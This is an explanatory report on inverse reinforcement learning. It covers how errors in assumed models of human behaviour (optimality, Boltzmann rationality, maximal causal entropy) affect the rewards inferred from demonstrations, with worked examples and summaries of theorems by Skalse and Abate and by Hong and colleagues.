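# How Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning Is to Wrong Models of Human Behaviour

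## How a reward is inferred from behaviour, and where the assumptions enter

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that tries to infer what a person wants from what the person does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each step an agent can take, and an algorithm searches by trial and error for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. A reward function is easy to write for chess, where a win can count 1 and a loss −1, but nobody has a comparable rule for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the reverse problem of finding the reward that explains a given behaviour.

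Economists had by then spent more than a decade on nearly the same problem under the name dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both literatures in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and find that they have converged on much the same mathematics. The largest published application they know of is from Google Maps, where researchers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and reported that route recommendations improved by 16 to 24 per cent.

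Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from the recorded behaviour of a demonstrator, who may be a person or a simulated agent. The record does not show what the demonstrator wants, so the learner (the algorithm that infers the reward) needs a behavioural model, an assumption about which behaviour a given reward would produce. The learner then looks for a reward that would have produced the recorded behaviour under that model. If the demonstrator behaves differently from what the model assumes, the model is misspecified, and the inferred reward may be wrong even with unlimited data and a flawless algorithm.

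### The setting

Most work in the field describes the demonstrator's situation as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the dynamics (the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next), a distribution over starting states, a reward function R(s, a, s′) that depends on the state, the action and the next state, and a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1, by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on the history before them. If the successive steps bring rewards R₀, R₁, R₂ and so on, the total is

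R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

A policy gives the probability π(a | s) of each action a in each state s. Ranking all policies by their expected total reward produces the policy ordering, and the policies at the top of it are optimal. It also helps to have a value for single actions. Write Q(s, a) for the expected total from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. It satisfies

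Q(s, a) = expected value of [ R(s, a, s′) + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ].

The example used throughout is a walker at a fork. One road leads in a single step to a prize worth 1. The other leads to a prize worth θ (theta), which the walker reaches on the fifth step, with no reward before then. The walker cannot turn back, and the walk ends at the prize. The true value of θ is 3, and the walker discounts at γ = 0.95 per step. The near road is then worth 1 and the far road 0.95⁴ × 3 = 0.8145 × 3, or about 2.44, so a sensible walker takes the far road.

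The learner sees only that choice. If it assumes the walker is optimal, it can conclude that 0.8145 × θ is at least 1, so θ is at least about 1.23, the value at which the walker would be indifferent. This conclusion is correct but weak, because it allows θ to be 1.3, 3 or 300.

Even this modest conclusion depends on several assumptions. The factor 0.8145 holds only if the walker discounts by 5 per cent a step and believes the far road is five steps long. The comparison with 1 makes sense only if the walker knew about the near prize and could have taken it. If the walker sometimes makes mistakes, the choice supports only a statement about odds, not a strict inequality.

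### Three models of the demonstrator

Most work in the field uses one of three behavioural models. The model just applied is optimality, which Ng and Russell used. It assumes that the demonstrator takes an action only if no other action has a higher Q.

Boltzmann rationality leaves room for error. Better actions are exponentially more likely:

π(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over all the actions a′ open in that state. The rationality parameter β (beta) fixes how reliably the better action wins. At β = 0 the demonstrator chooses at random, and as β grows the behaviour approaches optimality. With β = 1 the walker at the fork goes far about 81 per cent of the time.

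Because the frequency of a walker's errors depends on how much is at stake, the learner can use those errors to estimate θ itself, whereas a perfect walker gave only a lower bound. The logarithm of the odds between two actions equals β times the difference in their values. A learner that watches many walks, sees 81 per cent go far and knows that β is 1 can therefore solve ln(0.81/0.19) = 0.8145θ − 1 and get θ ≈ 3.0. This estimate depends on knowing β.

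The third model, maximal causal entropy, has the demonstrator maximise reward plus a bonus for randomness:

expected value of Σ γᵗ [ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) + αH(π(sₜ)) ].

H is the Shannon entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its choices, and α (alpha) is the weight on it. The solution again has the exponential form, with 1/α in the place of β and with a "soft" action value in the place of Q:

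Qα(s, a) = expected value of [ R(s, a, s′) + γα ln Σ exp(Qα(s′, a′)/α) ].

The soft value replaces the maximum over next actions with a smoothed maximum, which is higher when several next actions are good. At the plain fork, neither road offers further choices, so with α = 1 the model gives the same 81 per cent. If the far road splits into two equally good lanes after its first step, the probability of taking it stays at 81 per cent under Boltzmann rationality. Under maximal causal entropy, the far road gains a bonus of 0.95 × ln 2, about 0.66, and the walker takes it 89 per cent of the time. A learner that assumed the wrong model of the two would misjudge θ even if everything else were right.

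The entropy model has two justifications, neither of which is a finding about people. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a traveller choosing between a direct train and a slightly faster route with several connections. A traveller who knows that things go wrong may prefer the direct train because it leaves more room for mistakes, and the entropy bonus roughly captures this. Economists reach the same formula by assuming that people always choose optimally, but that each option also has a momentary appeal the observer cannot see. If these appeals are independent from one moment to the next and follow the bell-like extreme value distribution, the choices look random to the observer, with exactly the frequencies of the entropy model. Rawat and Rust see no clear economic reason why anyone should care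 about the entropy of their own policy, and they concede that computational convenience drives the assumptions about the unseen appeals.

### Several rewards fit the same behaviour

Even if the behavioural model is exactly right and the data unlimited, the learner cannot determine the reward uniquely. In an environment with 10 states and 3 actions, a reward function of the form R(s, a, s′) has 300 values, while a policy has only 20 free parameters. Three ways of changing a reward matter in the rest of this report.

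**Positive scaling** multiplies every reward by the same positive number. If the prizes at the fork are worth 10 and 30 instead of 1 and 3, the roads are worth 10 and 24.4, so the far road is still the better choice.

**Potential shaping** assigns a number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of every step. Suppose γ is 0.95, and Φ is 1 at the first stop on the far road and 0 everywhere else. Stepping onto the far road then earns an extra 0.95, and the next step's reward falls by 1. That loss comes one step later, so it is discounted to 0.95 and the total is unchanged. In general, the discounted additions along any path cancel except for −Φ of the starting state, which is the same for every policy.

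**S′-redistribution** moves reward between the outcomes of an action while keeping its expected reward the same (S′ stands for the next state). If the prize on the far road is at a stall that is open half the time, a reward of 6 when it is open and 0 when it is shut has the same expected value as 3 in either case, or as 10 when open and −4 when shut. Rewards for steps that can never happen can take any value.

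How much of this ambiguity a learner can resolve depends on its model of behaviour. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved that two rewards produce the same Boltzmann-rational policy exactly when they differ by potential shaping and S′-redistribution, and that the same holds for maximal causal entropy policies. Scaling the reward is not included because it changes the behaviour. For example, with β = 1 and prizes of 10 and 30, the walker would hardly ever take the near road.

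Many more rewards are consistent with optimal behaviour. One can pick any value for each state, then set the rewards so that the optimal actions achieve exactly those values and every other action falls short by any positive amount. Every reward built this way has the same optimal policies as the original.

Rawat and Rust show that, in the entropy model, setting the reward of each action to the logarithm of its observed probability always fits the behaviour perfectly. At the fork this gives −0.21 for turning onto the far road, −1.66 for taking the near one and 0 for everything else, including the arrival at the prize. The walker's record at this fork could not rule this reward out, because it is the true reward after potential shaping, with the walker's own soft state values as Φ. The learner reached θ ≈ 3.0 instead only because it assumed that the near prize was worth 1 and all other steps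 were worth nothing. Economists often make a similar assumption by fixing the reward of one reference action in every state. Rawat and Rust call this "far from innocuous", because if the assumption is wrong, the model still fits perfectly but the recovered reward is false.

### When an inexact reward is still safe to optimise

Much of this ambiguity is harmless if an algorithm will optimise the inferred reward, because that reward only has to lead to the same behaviour as the true one. "The same behaviour" can be defined exactly in two ways.

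The weaker standard requires the inferred reward and the true reward to have the same optimal policies. The stronger standard requires them to have the same policy ordering, meaning that they rank all policies the same way. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that two rewards have the same policy ordering exactly when some combination of potential shaping, S′-redistribution and positive scaling turns one into the other.

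At a fork with two roads, the standards coincide. Suppose there is also a bench at the fork, worth 0 to the walker, and the learner wrongly infers that it is worth 2. The far road, at 2.44, is still best, so the weaker standard holds. But the inferred reward now ranks the bench above the near prize, while the walker ranks it below. This matters when the optimiser is imperfect, because an algorithm that never finds the far prize, which lies behind four steps without reward, would settle on the bench. Skalse and colleagues want the whole ordering to be right because practical algorithms often miss the true optimum.

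Under the noisy models, Boltzmann rationality and maximal causal entropy, the only changes of reward that the learner cannot detect are those that preserve the ordering. A learner with the right model and enough data therefore infers a reward that is safe by the stronger standard. Under optimality, the inferred reward meets only the weaker standard, except in the very smallest environments. Both guarantees hold only in the environment where the learner observed the demonstrator, with the same dynamics and discount factor.

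They also assume that the behavioural model is correct. Whether they still hold when the model is wrong depends on the type of error, as the next theorems establish. Because both standards are all-or-nothing, the report must then introduce a graded distance between rewards.

### Copying a person and understanding one

Whether an incorrect reward does harm depends on how it is used. Skalse and Abate distinguish two uses of inverse reinforcement learning. In imitation learning, the aim is to reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour, so a reward that helps with this is good even if it does not resemble the demonstrator's motives. In preference elicitation, the aim is to find out what the demonstrator wants, so a reward that only fits the behaviour is not enough.

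The reward built from logarithms reproduces the walker's choices at this fork perfectly, but it fails to predict how they would change if the far road were shortened to two steps. A walker who values the prize at 3 would then go far 86 per cent of the time, while the logarithmic reward, which assigns no value to the prize, still predicts 81 per cent. It would therefore not help a planner decide whether the shortcut was worth building.

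Economists mostly work on questions of that second kind. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax had hardly varied, so researchers had little to extrapolate from. They inferred car owners' preferences from behaviour under the existing tax, then used those preferences to predict the effects of taxes nobody had tried. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut emissions. These conclusions depend on the inferred preferences being close to the real ones, since the existing behaviour alone could not support them. Errors in the behavioural model are most dangerous here, because a model can be wrong about preferences and still fit the existing behaviour well.

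### Why the model is always partly wrong

Skalse and Abate argue that a complete account of how people's preferences produce their behaviour would settle many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology. A model in which people take the best action, with some noise, is much simpler than such an account would be. Researchers can improve the model by adding known human tendencies or by learning it from data, but Skalse and Abate do not expect anyone to remove every error, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

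As evidence, they cite *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021), by Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues. In the method it studies, one network learns to tell the agent's behaviour from the demonstrator's, and the agent earns reward when the network misclassifies its behaviour as the demonstrator's. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues trained more than 500,000 agents on ten simulated tasks. For two of these, in which a robot hand opens a door or hammers in a nail, they had recordings of human operators as well as demonstrations by a trained agent. The design choices that worked best with the artificial demonstrations often did not work best with the human ones. For instance, the most successful reward formula changed, and showing the discriminating network the demonstrator's actions helped on most tasks with artificial data but hurt performance with human data.

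Unlike the agent's recordings, the human ones include pauses in which the operators sat idle, perhaps thinking, before their next move. The operators' choices may also have depended on more than the current state, which a policy as defined above cannot express. They also decided when the task was finished, whereas the agent had to run for exactly 200 steps.

This is decent evidence that people do not act like trained agents, and weaker evidence about the three models. Orsini and colleagues had human data for only two tasks, and they say it is hard to draw general conclusions from them. Their artificial demonstrations came from reinforcement learning agents, not from the Boltzmann formula, and the freedom to stop early comes from the recording set-up as much as from human psychology. The experiment does not measure how far any person is from Boltzmann rationality.

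Suppose the walker has a third action, waiting, and that each step takes a second. The walker typically stands at the fork for nine seconds, reading the signpost, before setting off down the far road, so waiting is nine times as frequent as going in that state. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 attributes this to a difference in value, and infers that the value of waiting exceeds that of going by ln 9, or about 2.2.

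## Which modelling errors leave the inferred goal intact

When the walker stands reading the signpost, the learner infers a reward that would make a planner stay at the fork for ever. Other errors in the behavioural model do no such harm. If the walker's β were 0.5 while the learner assumed 1, the learner would put the far prize at 2.1 instead of 3 but would still rank the far road first. In 2023 Skalse and Abate worked out exactly which errors are harmless under each of the three standard models, and their 2024 paper extends the classification.

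### When a model counts as robust

Two functions, f and g, each map a reward function to a policy. The function g describes how the demonstrator really behaves, and f describes how the learner assumes the demonstrator behaves. The model is misspecified when f and g differ. A demonstrator with true reward R* follows the policy g(R*). The learner observes enough behaviour to know this policy exactly, then returns a reward R for which f(R) = g(R*). The results apply to any algorithm that ends up explaining its data perfectly under f.

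The next ingredient is a rule for when the returned reward is close enough to R*. Skalse and Abate sort all reward functions into groups and accept R if it falls into the same group as R*. The two standards already described, the same optimal policies and the same policy ordering, give two ways of sorting. Rewards in the same group are equivalent. For a given sorting, f is robust to misspecification with g when four things are true:

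- Whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), the rewards R₁ and R₂ are equivalent.
- Every policy that g can produce is also a policy that f can produce, for some reward.
- Whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂), the rewards R₁ and R₂ are equivalent.
- f and g are not the same function.

The most important condition in the definition links f to g and guarantees that any reward the learner returns is equivalent to the true one. The requirement that f and g differ simply ensures that there is an error to be robust to.

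The requirement that f can produce the observed behaviour excludes data that no reward can explain under f. Suppose the learner assumes Boltzmann rationality and the walker never takes the near road. For any finite prize, a Boltzmann-rational walker would sometimes take the near road, so no reward fits. A naive algorithm would increase θ without limit, while a more careful one might stop at some finite value. Skalse and Abate exclude such cases because they want results that hold for every algorithm. They expect most sensible algorithms to treat an action that never occurs as one that occurs rarely, in which case the results should hold without this condition.

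The requirement on f alone means that the learner would succeed if its model were correct. Although the model is wrong by assumption, this requirement is needed to exclude cases where the learner succeeds by accident. Take four rewards A, B, C and D, where A is equivalent to B and C to D, but B is not equivalent to C. Suppose that f assigns the same policy to B and C, so a learner using f cannot tell them apart. Suppose also that a demonstrator with reward B follows the policy f predicts for A, and one with reward C follows the policy f predicts for D. The learner then always infers a reward equivalent to the true one, but only because g never produces the ambiguous policy, so Skalse and Abate do not count this as robustness.

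### Harmless errors and equivalent rewards

Checking the definition for every conceivable g would be hopeless, but one lemma makes it unnecessary. Suppose that f would identify the right group if it were correct. Then f is robust to g exactly when g differs from f and

g(R) = f(t(R)) for every reward R,

where t is some rule that swaps each reward for an equivalent one. An error is harmless, in other words, when the demonstrator acts as the learner would expect of somebody with an equivalent reward.

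Suppose g has this form. The learner observes f(t(R*)) and returns an R with f(R) = f(t(R*)). Since f never gives the same policy to rewards from different groups, R is equivalent to t(R*), which is equivalent to R*. Conversely, suppose f is robust to g. For any reward R, the policy g(R) is possible under f, so there is a reward t(R) with f(t(R)) = g(R). Robustness then implies that t(R) is equivalent to R.

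We can therefore find the harmless errors by listing the changes of reward that stay within a group and applying f after each one. If f gives the same policy to all the rewards in each group, then f(t(R)) = f(R) for every permitted t, so g is identical to f and no error is harmless. Harmless errors exist only if the policy that f gives depends on some feature of the reward that the sorting ignores.

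If the demonstrator's g gives the same policy for two rewards from different groups, no f is robust to g, so a wrong model never makes up for uninformative behaviour. Robustness is usually symmetric. If f and g can produce the same set of policies and f is robust to g, then g is robust to f.

### Which rewards rank all policies alike

Applying the lemma to the policy ordering requires knowing every change of reward that preserves the ordering. These changes are the shaping, redistribution and scaling described earlier, in any combination. The hard part of Skalse and Abate's proof is showing that no other changes preserve the ordering.

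A policy's expected total reward is the sum of d(s, a) × r(s, a) over all states and actions, where d(s, a) is the discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s, and r(s, a) is the expected reward for doing so. This total is linear in the visit counts d(s, a), and the visit counts of all policies fill a solid region. If two linear functions rank every point of such a region in the same way, one must be a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. Scaling the reward accounts for the multiple, and shaping with a suitable potential at the starting states accounts for the constant.

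The remaining case is pairs of rewards that give every policy exactly the same total. Counting dimensions shows that such rewards differ only by shaping and S′-redistribution. An environment with 10 states and 3 actions has 30 expected rewards r(s, a). The visit counts span only 21 dimensions, so there are 9 independent ways to change r without changing any policy's total. Shaping accounts for all 9, because there are 10 potentials and one requirement on them, that they average zero over the starting states. S′-redistribution covers the step from rewards that depend on the next state to their expected values.

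The distribution over starting states does not matter, unlike the discount factor and the dynamics. If two rewards order policies the same way under one such distribution, they do so under every other, as long as every state is reachable.

### Boltzmann rationality

A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that the most frequent action in each state is the best one. It therefore recovers the right optimal policies from any demonstrator who gives every action a nonzero probability and gives the best actions the highest probability in every state, whatever the reward. Skalse and Abate prove that it is guaranteed to do so only with these demonstrators.

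This large class includes Boltzmann-rational demonstrators with any β, people who pick the best action 80 per cent of the time and otherwise choose at random, and people who choose carefully in some states and carelessly in others. It excludes the walker at the signpost, whose most frequent action is to wait. The theorem cannot show whether people usually belong to the class, which depends on whether their errors are scattered or tend towards one particular wrong action.

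In a small example, a canteen offers curry, soup and a stale sandwich, worth 3, 2 and 0 to a regular diner. She takes the curry on 50 per cent of days, the soup on 20 per cent, and the sandwich on 30 per cent because it lies beside the till. A learner that assumes β = 1 uses the log odds to infer that the curry is worth ln(0.5/0.3), or 0.51, more than the sandwich and ln(0.5/0.2), or 0.92, more than the soup. If the learner sets the curry at 3, it values the sandwich at 2.49 and the soup at 2.08, so it correctly ranks the curry first but wrongly ranks the sandwich above the soup.

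So the learner identifies the best dish but reverses the order of the other two. This does no harm while there is curry. When the curry runs out, a planner that follows the inferred reward brings her the sandwich, worth 0, instead of the soup, worth 2. A reward with the right policy ordering would prevent this, because that ordering also ranks the policies that never choose curry.

Modelling errors change the ordering much more easily than they change the optimal policies. If the ordering must be preserved, the Boltzmann model is robust only to a wrong β. This is because, of the lemma's three transformations that preserve the ordering, only scaling changes Boltzmann behaviour, and multiplying the reward by 2 has the same effect as doubling β. If the diner were Boltzmann-rational with β = 0.5, she would take the three dishes on 55, 33 and 12 per cent of days. A learner that assumed β = 1 would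 infer gaps of 0.5 and 1 instead of 1 and 2, but would still rank the dishes correctly. The report later covers the practical effects of a wrong β.

A demonstrator's β may depend on their reward, so it does no harm if a diner who cares more about food also chooses more carefully. But β must be the same in every state. If her β is twice as high at dinner as at lunch, the learner still finds the best dish at each meal, but it overestimates the differences between dinners by a factor of two relative to those between lunches. It may then prefer a policy that gives her a slightly better dinner and a noticeably worse lunch.

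Even a demonstrator who ranks all the dishes correctly can leave the learner with the wrong ordering of policies. Suppose the diner takes the curry, soup and sandwich on 60, 30 and 10 per cent of days. The learner now infers the right order of dishes, but on a scale where the sandwich is worth 0 and the curry 3, it values the soup at 1.84 instead of 2. A policy of taking curry 65 per cent of the time and the sandwich otherwise is worth 1.95 on average. The diner therefore does better by always taking soup, but the learner ranks the mixture higher. Because policies include mixtures like this one, the learner must get the relative sizes of the rewards right as well as the order of single actions, and so few modelling errors leave the ordering of policies intact.

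### Maximal causal entropy

The same result for the policy ordering holds under maximal causal entropy, with the entropy weight α in place of β. The learner gets the ordering right exactly when the demonstrator also maximises reward plus entropy, whatever the weight. As before, scaling the reward changes behaviour under the model but not the policy ordering, and it has the same effect on behaviour as changing α.

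By the lemma, the inferred reward has the same optimal policies as the true one only if the demonstrator acts like an entropy maximiser whose reward also has those optimal policies. Skalse and Abate found no intuitive way to describe the demonstrators who meet this condition, and chose not to state it as a theorem.

Boltzmann-rational demonstrators do not always meet this condition. Suppose the far road at the fork splits again into two equally good lanes, and the far prize is worth 1.5. The far road is then worth 1.22 against 1 for the near road, and a Boltzmann-rational walker with β = 1 takes it 56 per cent of the time. A learner that assumes maximal causal entropy with α = 1 attributes 0.66 of the far road's 1.22 value to the split. It therefore infers that the far prize is worth only 0.69, which makes the near road look better.

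The opposite mistake is also possible. If the far prize is worth 1, the near road is better, but an entropy-maximising walker with α = 1 still goes far 62 per cent of the time because of the two lanes. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality then infers a far prize of 1.81. In both cases, the assumed formula and the true one are hard to tell apart at a plain fork, and the planner takes the wrong road.

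In a summary for general readers in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) call the Boltzmann model robust to at least moderate misspecification. They place the entropy model somewhere between the Boltzmann and optimality models in robustness.

### Optimality

The optimality model is not robust to any error. Skalse and Abate record only which actions an optimal demonstrator takes, ignoring how often it picks each of several equally good ones. If the demonstrator takes every optimal action at least sometimes, this record identifies the optimal policies. It cannot identify the policy ordering, because there are too few possible records. With 10 states and 3 actions, each state has 7 possible sets of optimal actions, so there are 7¹⁰ (about 282 million) possible records but infinitely many orderings. The 2024 version notes one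 exception, an environment with a single state and two actions.

Under this model, behaviour reveals only the optimal policies, so it lacks the tolerance for error that β provides, and ordinary noise is enough to make the inference wrong. The walker who takes the near road 19 per cent of the time takes both roads, so a strict optimality learner has to conclude that both are optimal. It therefore infers that the far prize is worth 1.23, the value at which the two roads are equally good, when its true value is 3.

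As Skalse and Abate say, it is unsurprising that a model that allows for mistakes copes better with them. The theorem also shows that the optimality model cannot tolerate even small or rare departures from optimality if the learner applies it strictly.

### Other behavioural models

The tolerance for a wrong β or α probably extends beyond these two formulas. Skalse and Abate consider any model that is continuous, meaning that a small change in reward produces only a small change in behaviour. Suppose the scale of the reward had no effect on the policy in such a model. Multiplying a reward by 0.1, then 0.01, then 0.001 would leave the policy unchanged while the reward approached zero everywhere. By continuity, the policy would have to equal the policy for the zero reward. This holds for every starting reward, so all rewards would produce the same behaviour and nobody could infer anything from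 it. In a useful continuous model, the policy must therefore change with scale for at least some rewards.

A second result is that no continuous model can both produce every policy that gives all actions some chance and distinguish two rewards exactly when they order policies differently. Counting dimensions makes this plausible. With 10 states and 3 actions, policies vary in 20 independent ways, while policy orderings vary in only 19. A continuous model that can produce every such policy and determines the ordering must therefore depend on some feature of the reward that doesn't affect the ordering. By the lemma, some errors in such a model are harmless.

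Scale is the natural candidate, which suggests that many other models would be robust to errors in a parameter that works like β, but this has not been proved. Skalse and Abate concede that a model might respond to scale only when rewards are close to zero, though they find that somewhat unnatural. They also have not classified the models that psychologists would consider more realistic, such as prospect theory, in which losses weigh more heavily than equal gains.

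### Restricted rewards and prior knowledge

All these results require the learner to succeed for every reward function that the states and actions allow. In practice a learner often uses a smaller class, such as weighted sums of a few features or rewards that ignore the next state. Harmless errors stay harmless under such a restriction. The demonstrator's behaviour then matters only for rewards in the smaller class, so departures from the assumed model that occur only for other rewards are harmless too.

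Restricting the allowed reward functions may make a harmful modelling error harmless. An error causes failure only if the learner confuses two inequivalent rewards, and a restriction can remove every such pair. When all rewards are allowed, none of the three standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics. Skalse and Abate point out that the proof for the discount factor no longer applies if the reward function is nonzero for only a single transition, because no two such functions differ by shaping. They add that the discount factor then does not affect which policies are optimal.

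That claim holds where actions have certain outcomes, but it fails where outcomes are random. Suppose two roads lead to the same gate, and the only reward is 1 for the step through it. The short road reaches the gate in one step but is flooded half the time, which ends the walk. The long road takes four steps and is always open. At γ = 0.95 the short road is worth 0.48 and the long road 0.81, but at γ = 0.7 the short road is worth 0.35 and the long road 0.24. A learner that used the wrong discount factor could still send a planner down the wrong road.

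If rewards can depend on the state and action but not on the next state, redistribution alone is impossible, and so is shaping alone, except with a constant potential. The two can still be combined, because adding γ times the expected potential of the next state and subtracting the potential of the present state gives a reward that depends only on state and action.

Restricting the rewards can even make the learner's position worse, because it makes more behaviour impossible under f. Suppose the learner knows that nobody values a stale sandwich above soup and considers only rewards that respect this. No permitted reward now fits the diner who takes the sandwich on 30 per cent of days and the soup on 20. If the learner chooses the permitted reward that makes her record most likely, it will infer that she values the two equally. This is closer to the truth than inferring that she prefers the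 sandwich, but it is still wrong because she values the soup more.

Prior knowledge about the reward works in a similar way. Suppose the true reward lies in some set of likely rewards with probability 1 − δ, and the learner always returns a reward from that set when one fits the data. If f is robust to g within the set, the learner's reward is equivalent to the true one with probability at least 1 − δ. This guarantee requires the learner to favour rewards in the set. Skalse and Abate show that assumptions about the true reward alone do not make a learner with the wrong discount factor or dynamics robust, because it may still return an unlikely reward that fits the data.

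### Finite data and near misses

The theorems describe a learner that knows the demonstrator's policy exactly. A learner with a limited record can fail even when the demonstrator meets the condition. The first diner takes the curry on half of all days and the sandwich on 30 per cent, yet the sandwich will be ahead in about one in eight records of 20 lunches. The learner needs more observations to avoid this as the margin between the best action and its closest rival shrinks, and the theorems set no minimum for that margin.

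They also assume finitely many states and actions, a single agent, and a policy that depends only on the current state, which may exclude the human operators whose recordings Orsini and colleagues used.

A less obvious limit is that the test allows no degrees of equivalence between two rewards, which sometimes makes it too strict. Suppose the two lanes of the far road are equally good and the walker takes the left one 60 per cent of the time out of habit. The learner infers that the right lane is worse, so the inferred reward has different optimal policies from the true one and the model counts as not robust, even though a planner that always goes left loses nothing.

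The all-or-nothing criterion also ignores the size of an error. A learner whose reward estimate is off by a thousandth of a point may misorder two nearly equal policies, and it then counts as failing just as much as a learner that reverses the whole ordering. In 2023, Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct discount factor or nearly correct dynamics would lead to a similar policy ordering, but they left the question to later work.

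## How far a small modelling error can move the inferred reward

With a graded measure instead of an all-or-nothing test, researchers can ask whether a small error in the behavioural model leads to only a small error in the inferred reward. The two main analyses give different answers. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that under certain assumptions the error in the reward stays in proportion to the error in the model, which they took as encouragement to build better models of people. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors, and they advised caution about using the method to infer what people want. Both sets of theorems can hold because the two groups measure error differently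 and consider different sets of rewards.

### Measuring error by parameters and probabilities

Hong and colleagues describe the reward by one or more parameters, such as the value θ of the far prize. The learner chooses the parameters that make the recorded behaviour most probable under its behavioural model. The error in the reward is the squared distance between these parameters and the true ones. Hong and colleagues chose not to measure the reward lost in a new environment, because some environments magnify even a small difference between two rewards, and the learner does not know in advance which environment the planner will face.

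For the error in the model they use the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is the average, over the demonstrator's own choices, of the logarithm of a ratio: the demonstrator's probability for the chosen action divided by the model's. Suppose the walker takes the far road 78 per cent of the time, where the Boltzmann model predicts 80.9. The divergence is

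0.78 × ln(0.78/0.809) + 0.22 × ln(0.22/0.191) ≈ 0.0026.

It is 0 only when the two distributions agree, and infinite if the demonstrator ever does something that the model rules out.

The worst-case divergence is the largest such number over all states and all reward parameters. The weighted divergence uses only the true reward and averages over states in proportion to how often the demonstrator visits them. Hong and colleagues use the worst-case version for their negative result and the weighted version for their positive one, which makes both results stronger. The negative result shows that the inferred reward can be badly wrong even when the demonstrator is close to the model in every state and for every reward parameter. The bound in the positive result can stay small even when the model is far off in states the demonstrator rarely visits.

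### A tiny departure that ruins the inference

When actions are continuous, such as how hard to press a pedal, an arbitrarily small modelling error can make the inferred reward badly wrong. Hong and colleagues prove that for any such environment, any assumed model, any recorded demonstrations and any positive number, however small, there is a demonstrator whose worst-case divergence from the model is within that number, yet the learner's estimate is wrong by a large part of the parameter's whole range. They give a figure of about 71 per cent of the range, which is impossible when the estimate falls in the middle of an interval, but their construction does guarantee about half. The demonstrations are not unusual by their definition, because every recorded action is the one to which the demonstrator gives the highest probability density.

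The proof starts from the assumed model and raises the density in a narrow region around each recorded action, but only for one value of the reward parameter, chosen far from the learner's estimate. Narrowing these regions makes the divergence between the assumed and altered models as small as desired. Under the altered model, the recorded actions are strong evidence for the chosen parameter value, but the learner still uses the assumed model, so its estimate remains far from that value.

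Hong and colleagues give the example of a person who picks a number a between 0 and 1 and earns a^θ × (1 − a)^(1−θ). When θ is near 0 the best numbers are near 0, and when θ is near 1 they are near 1. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality and sees only the choice 0.99 infers that θ is close to 1. But suppose θ is actually close to 0, and the person follows the Boltzmann formula except in a window around 0.99, where the density is a billion times higher. If the window is 10⁻¹² wide, the person chooses a number in it about 6 times in 10,000. The divergence from the model is then only about 0.01, but the estimate of θ is wrong by nearly the full range.

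Hong and colleagues doubt that this happens in practice, and the example supports them. The quirk has to fall exactly on the recorded actions. Although 0.99 has the highest density, more than 99.9 per cent of new choices by the same person would fall elsewhere, and a choice of 0.9900001 would have its ordinary low density. The quirk also requires a continuous range of actions, because a dish that the model already expects on 20 per cent of days cannot become a billion times more likely.

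### When the error stays in proportion

The good news rests on an assumption called strong log-concavity. Plot the logarithm of an action's probability against the reward parameter. The curve must bend downwards everywhere, at a rate of at least some positive number c. Given this, Hong and colleagues prove that

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × weighted KL divergence.

With unlimited data, the learner picks the θ that maximises the average log-probability of the demonstrator's choices under the assumed model. This average is a dome-shaped function of θ with curvature at least c, so its value at the true θ is below its maximum by at least c/2 times the squared error in the estimate. No model can give the demonstrator's choices a higher average log-probability than the demonstrator's own policy does, and at the true θ the assumed model falls below that limit by exactly the KL divergence.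 The maximum is therefore above the value at the true θ by at most the KL divergence, so c/2 times the squared error is at most the KL divergence. This argument needs the dome shape only for the assumed model, whereas Hong and colleagues assume it for the true model as well. The last step of their printed proof averages one term over the wrong policy, but the argument above still proves the bound.

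In the fork example, suppose the learner knows that θ lies between 1 and 4. The curvature is 0.8145² times the probability of going far times the probability of going near. It is smallest at θ = 4, where it equals 0.057, so c = 0.057 and 2/c is about 35. The walker who goes far 78 per cent of the time has a divergence of 0.0026, so the squared error is at most 0.092 and the error at most 0.30. The learner infers 2.78 instead of 3, an error of 0.22.

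If θ could be as high as 10, the same calculation would give a c of 0.0005 and allow an error of 3.2. A walker would go for such a good prize more than 99.9 per cent of the time, and behaviour that hardly varies carries little information about θ. The theorem's bound is proportional to the modelling error, but the constant of proportion can be very large.

Intuitively, strong log-concavity means that as the parameter rises, an action that has begun to lose favour cannot regain it. Hong and colleagues compare this to someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla and does not switch to vanilla when the chocolate gets better. They also give a counterexample on a three-by-three grid, where going up from the centre is best when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. The log-probability of going up then has two peaks, with the same value at θ = 1 as at θ = 9. A learner that often sees the person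 go up cannot tell from this which side of the dip θ lies on, and a slight misfit elsewhere can move its estimate from one peak to the other.

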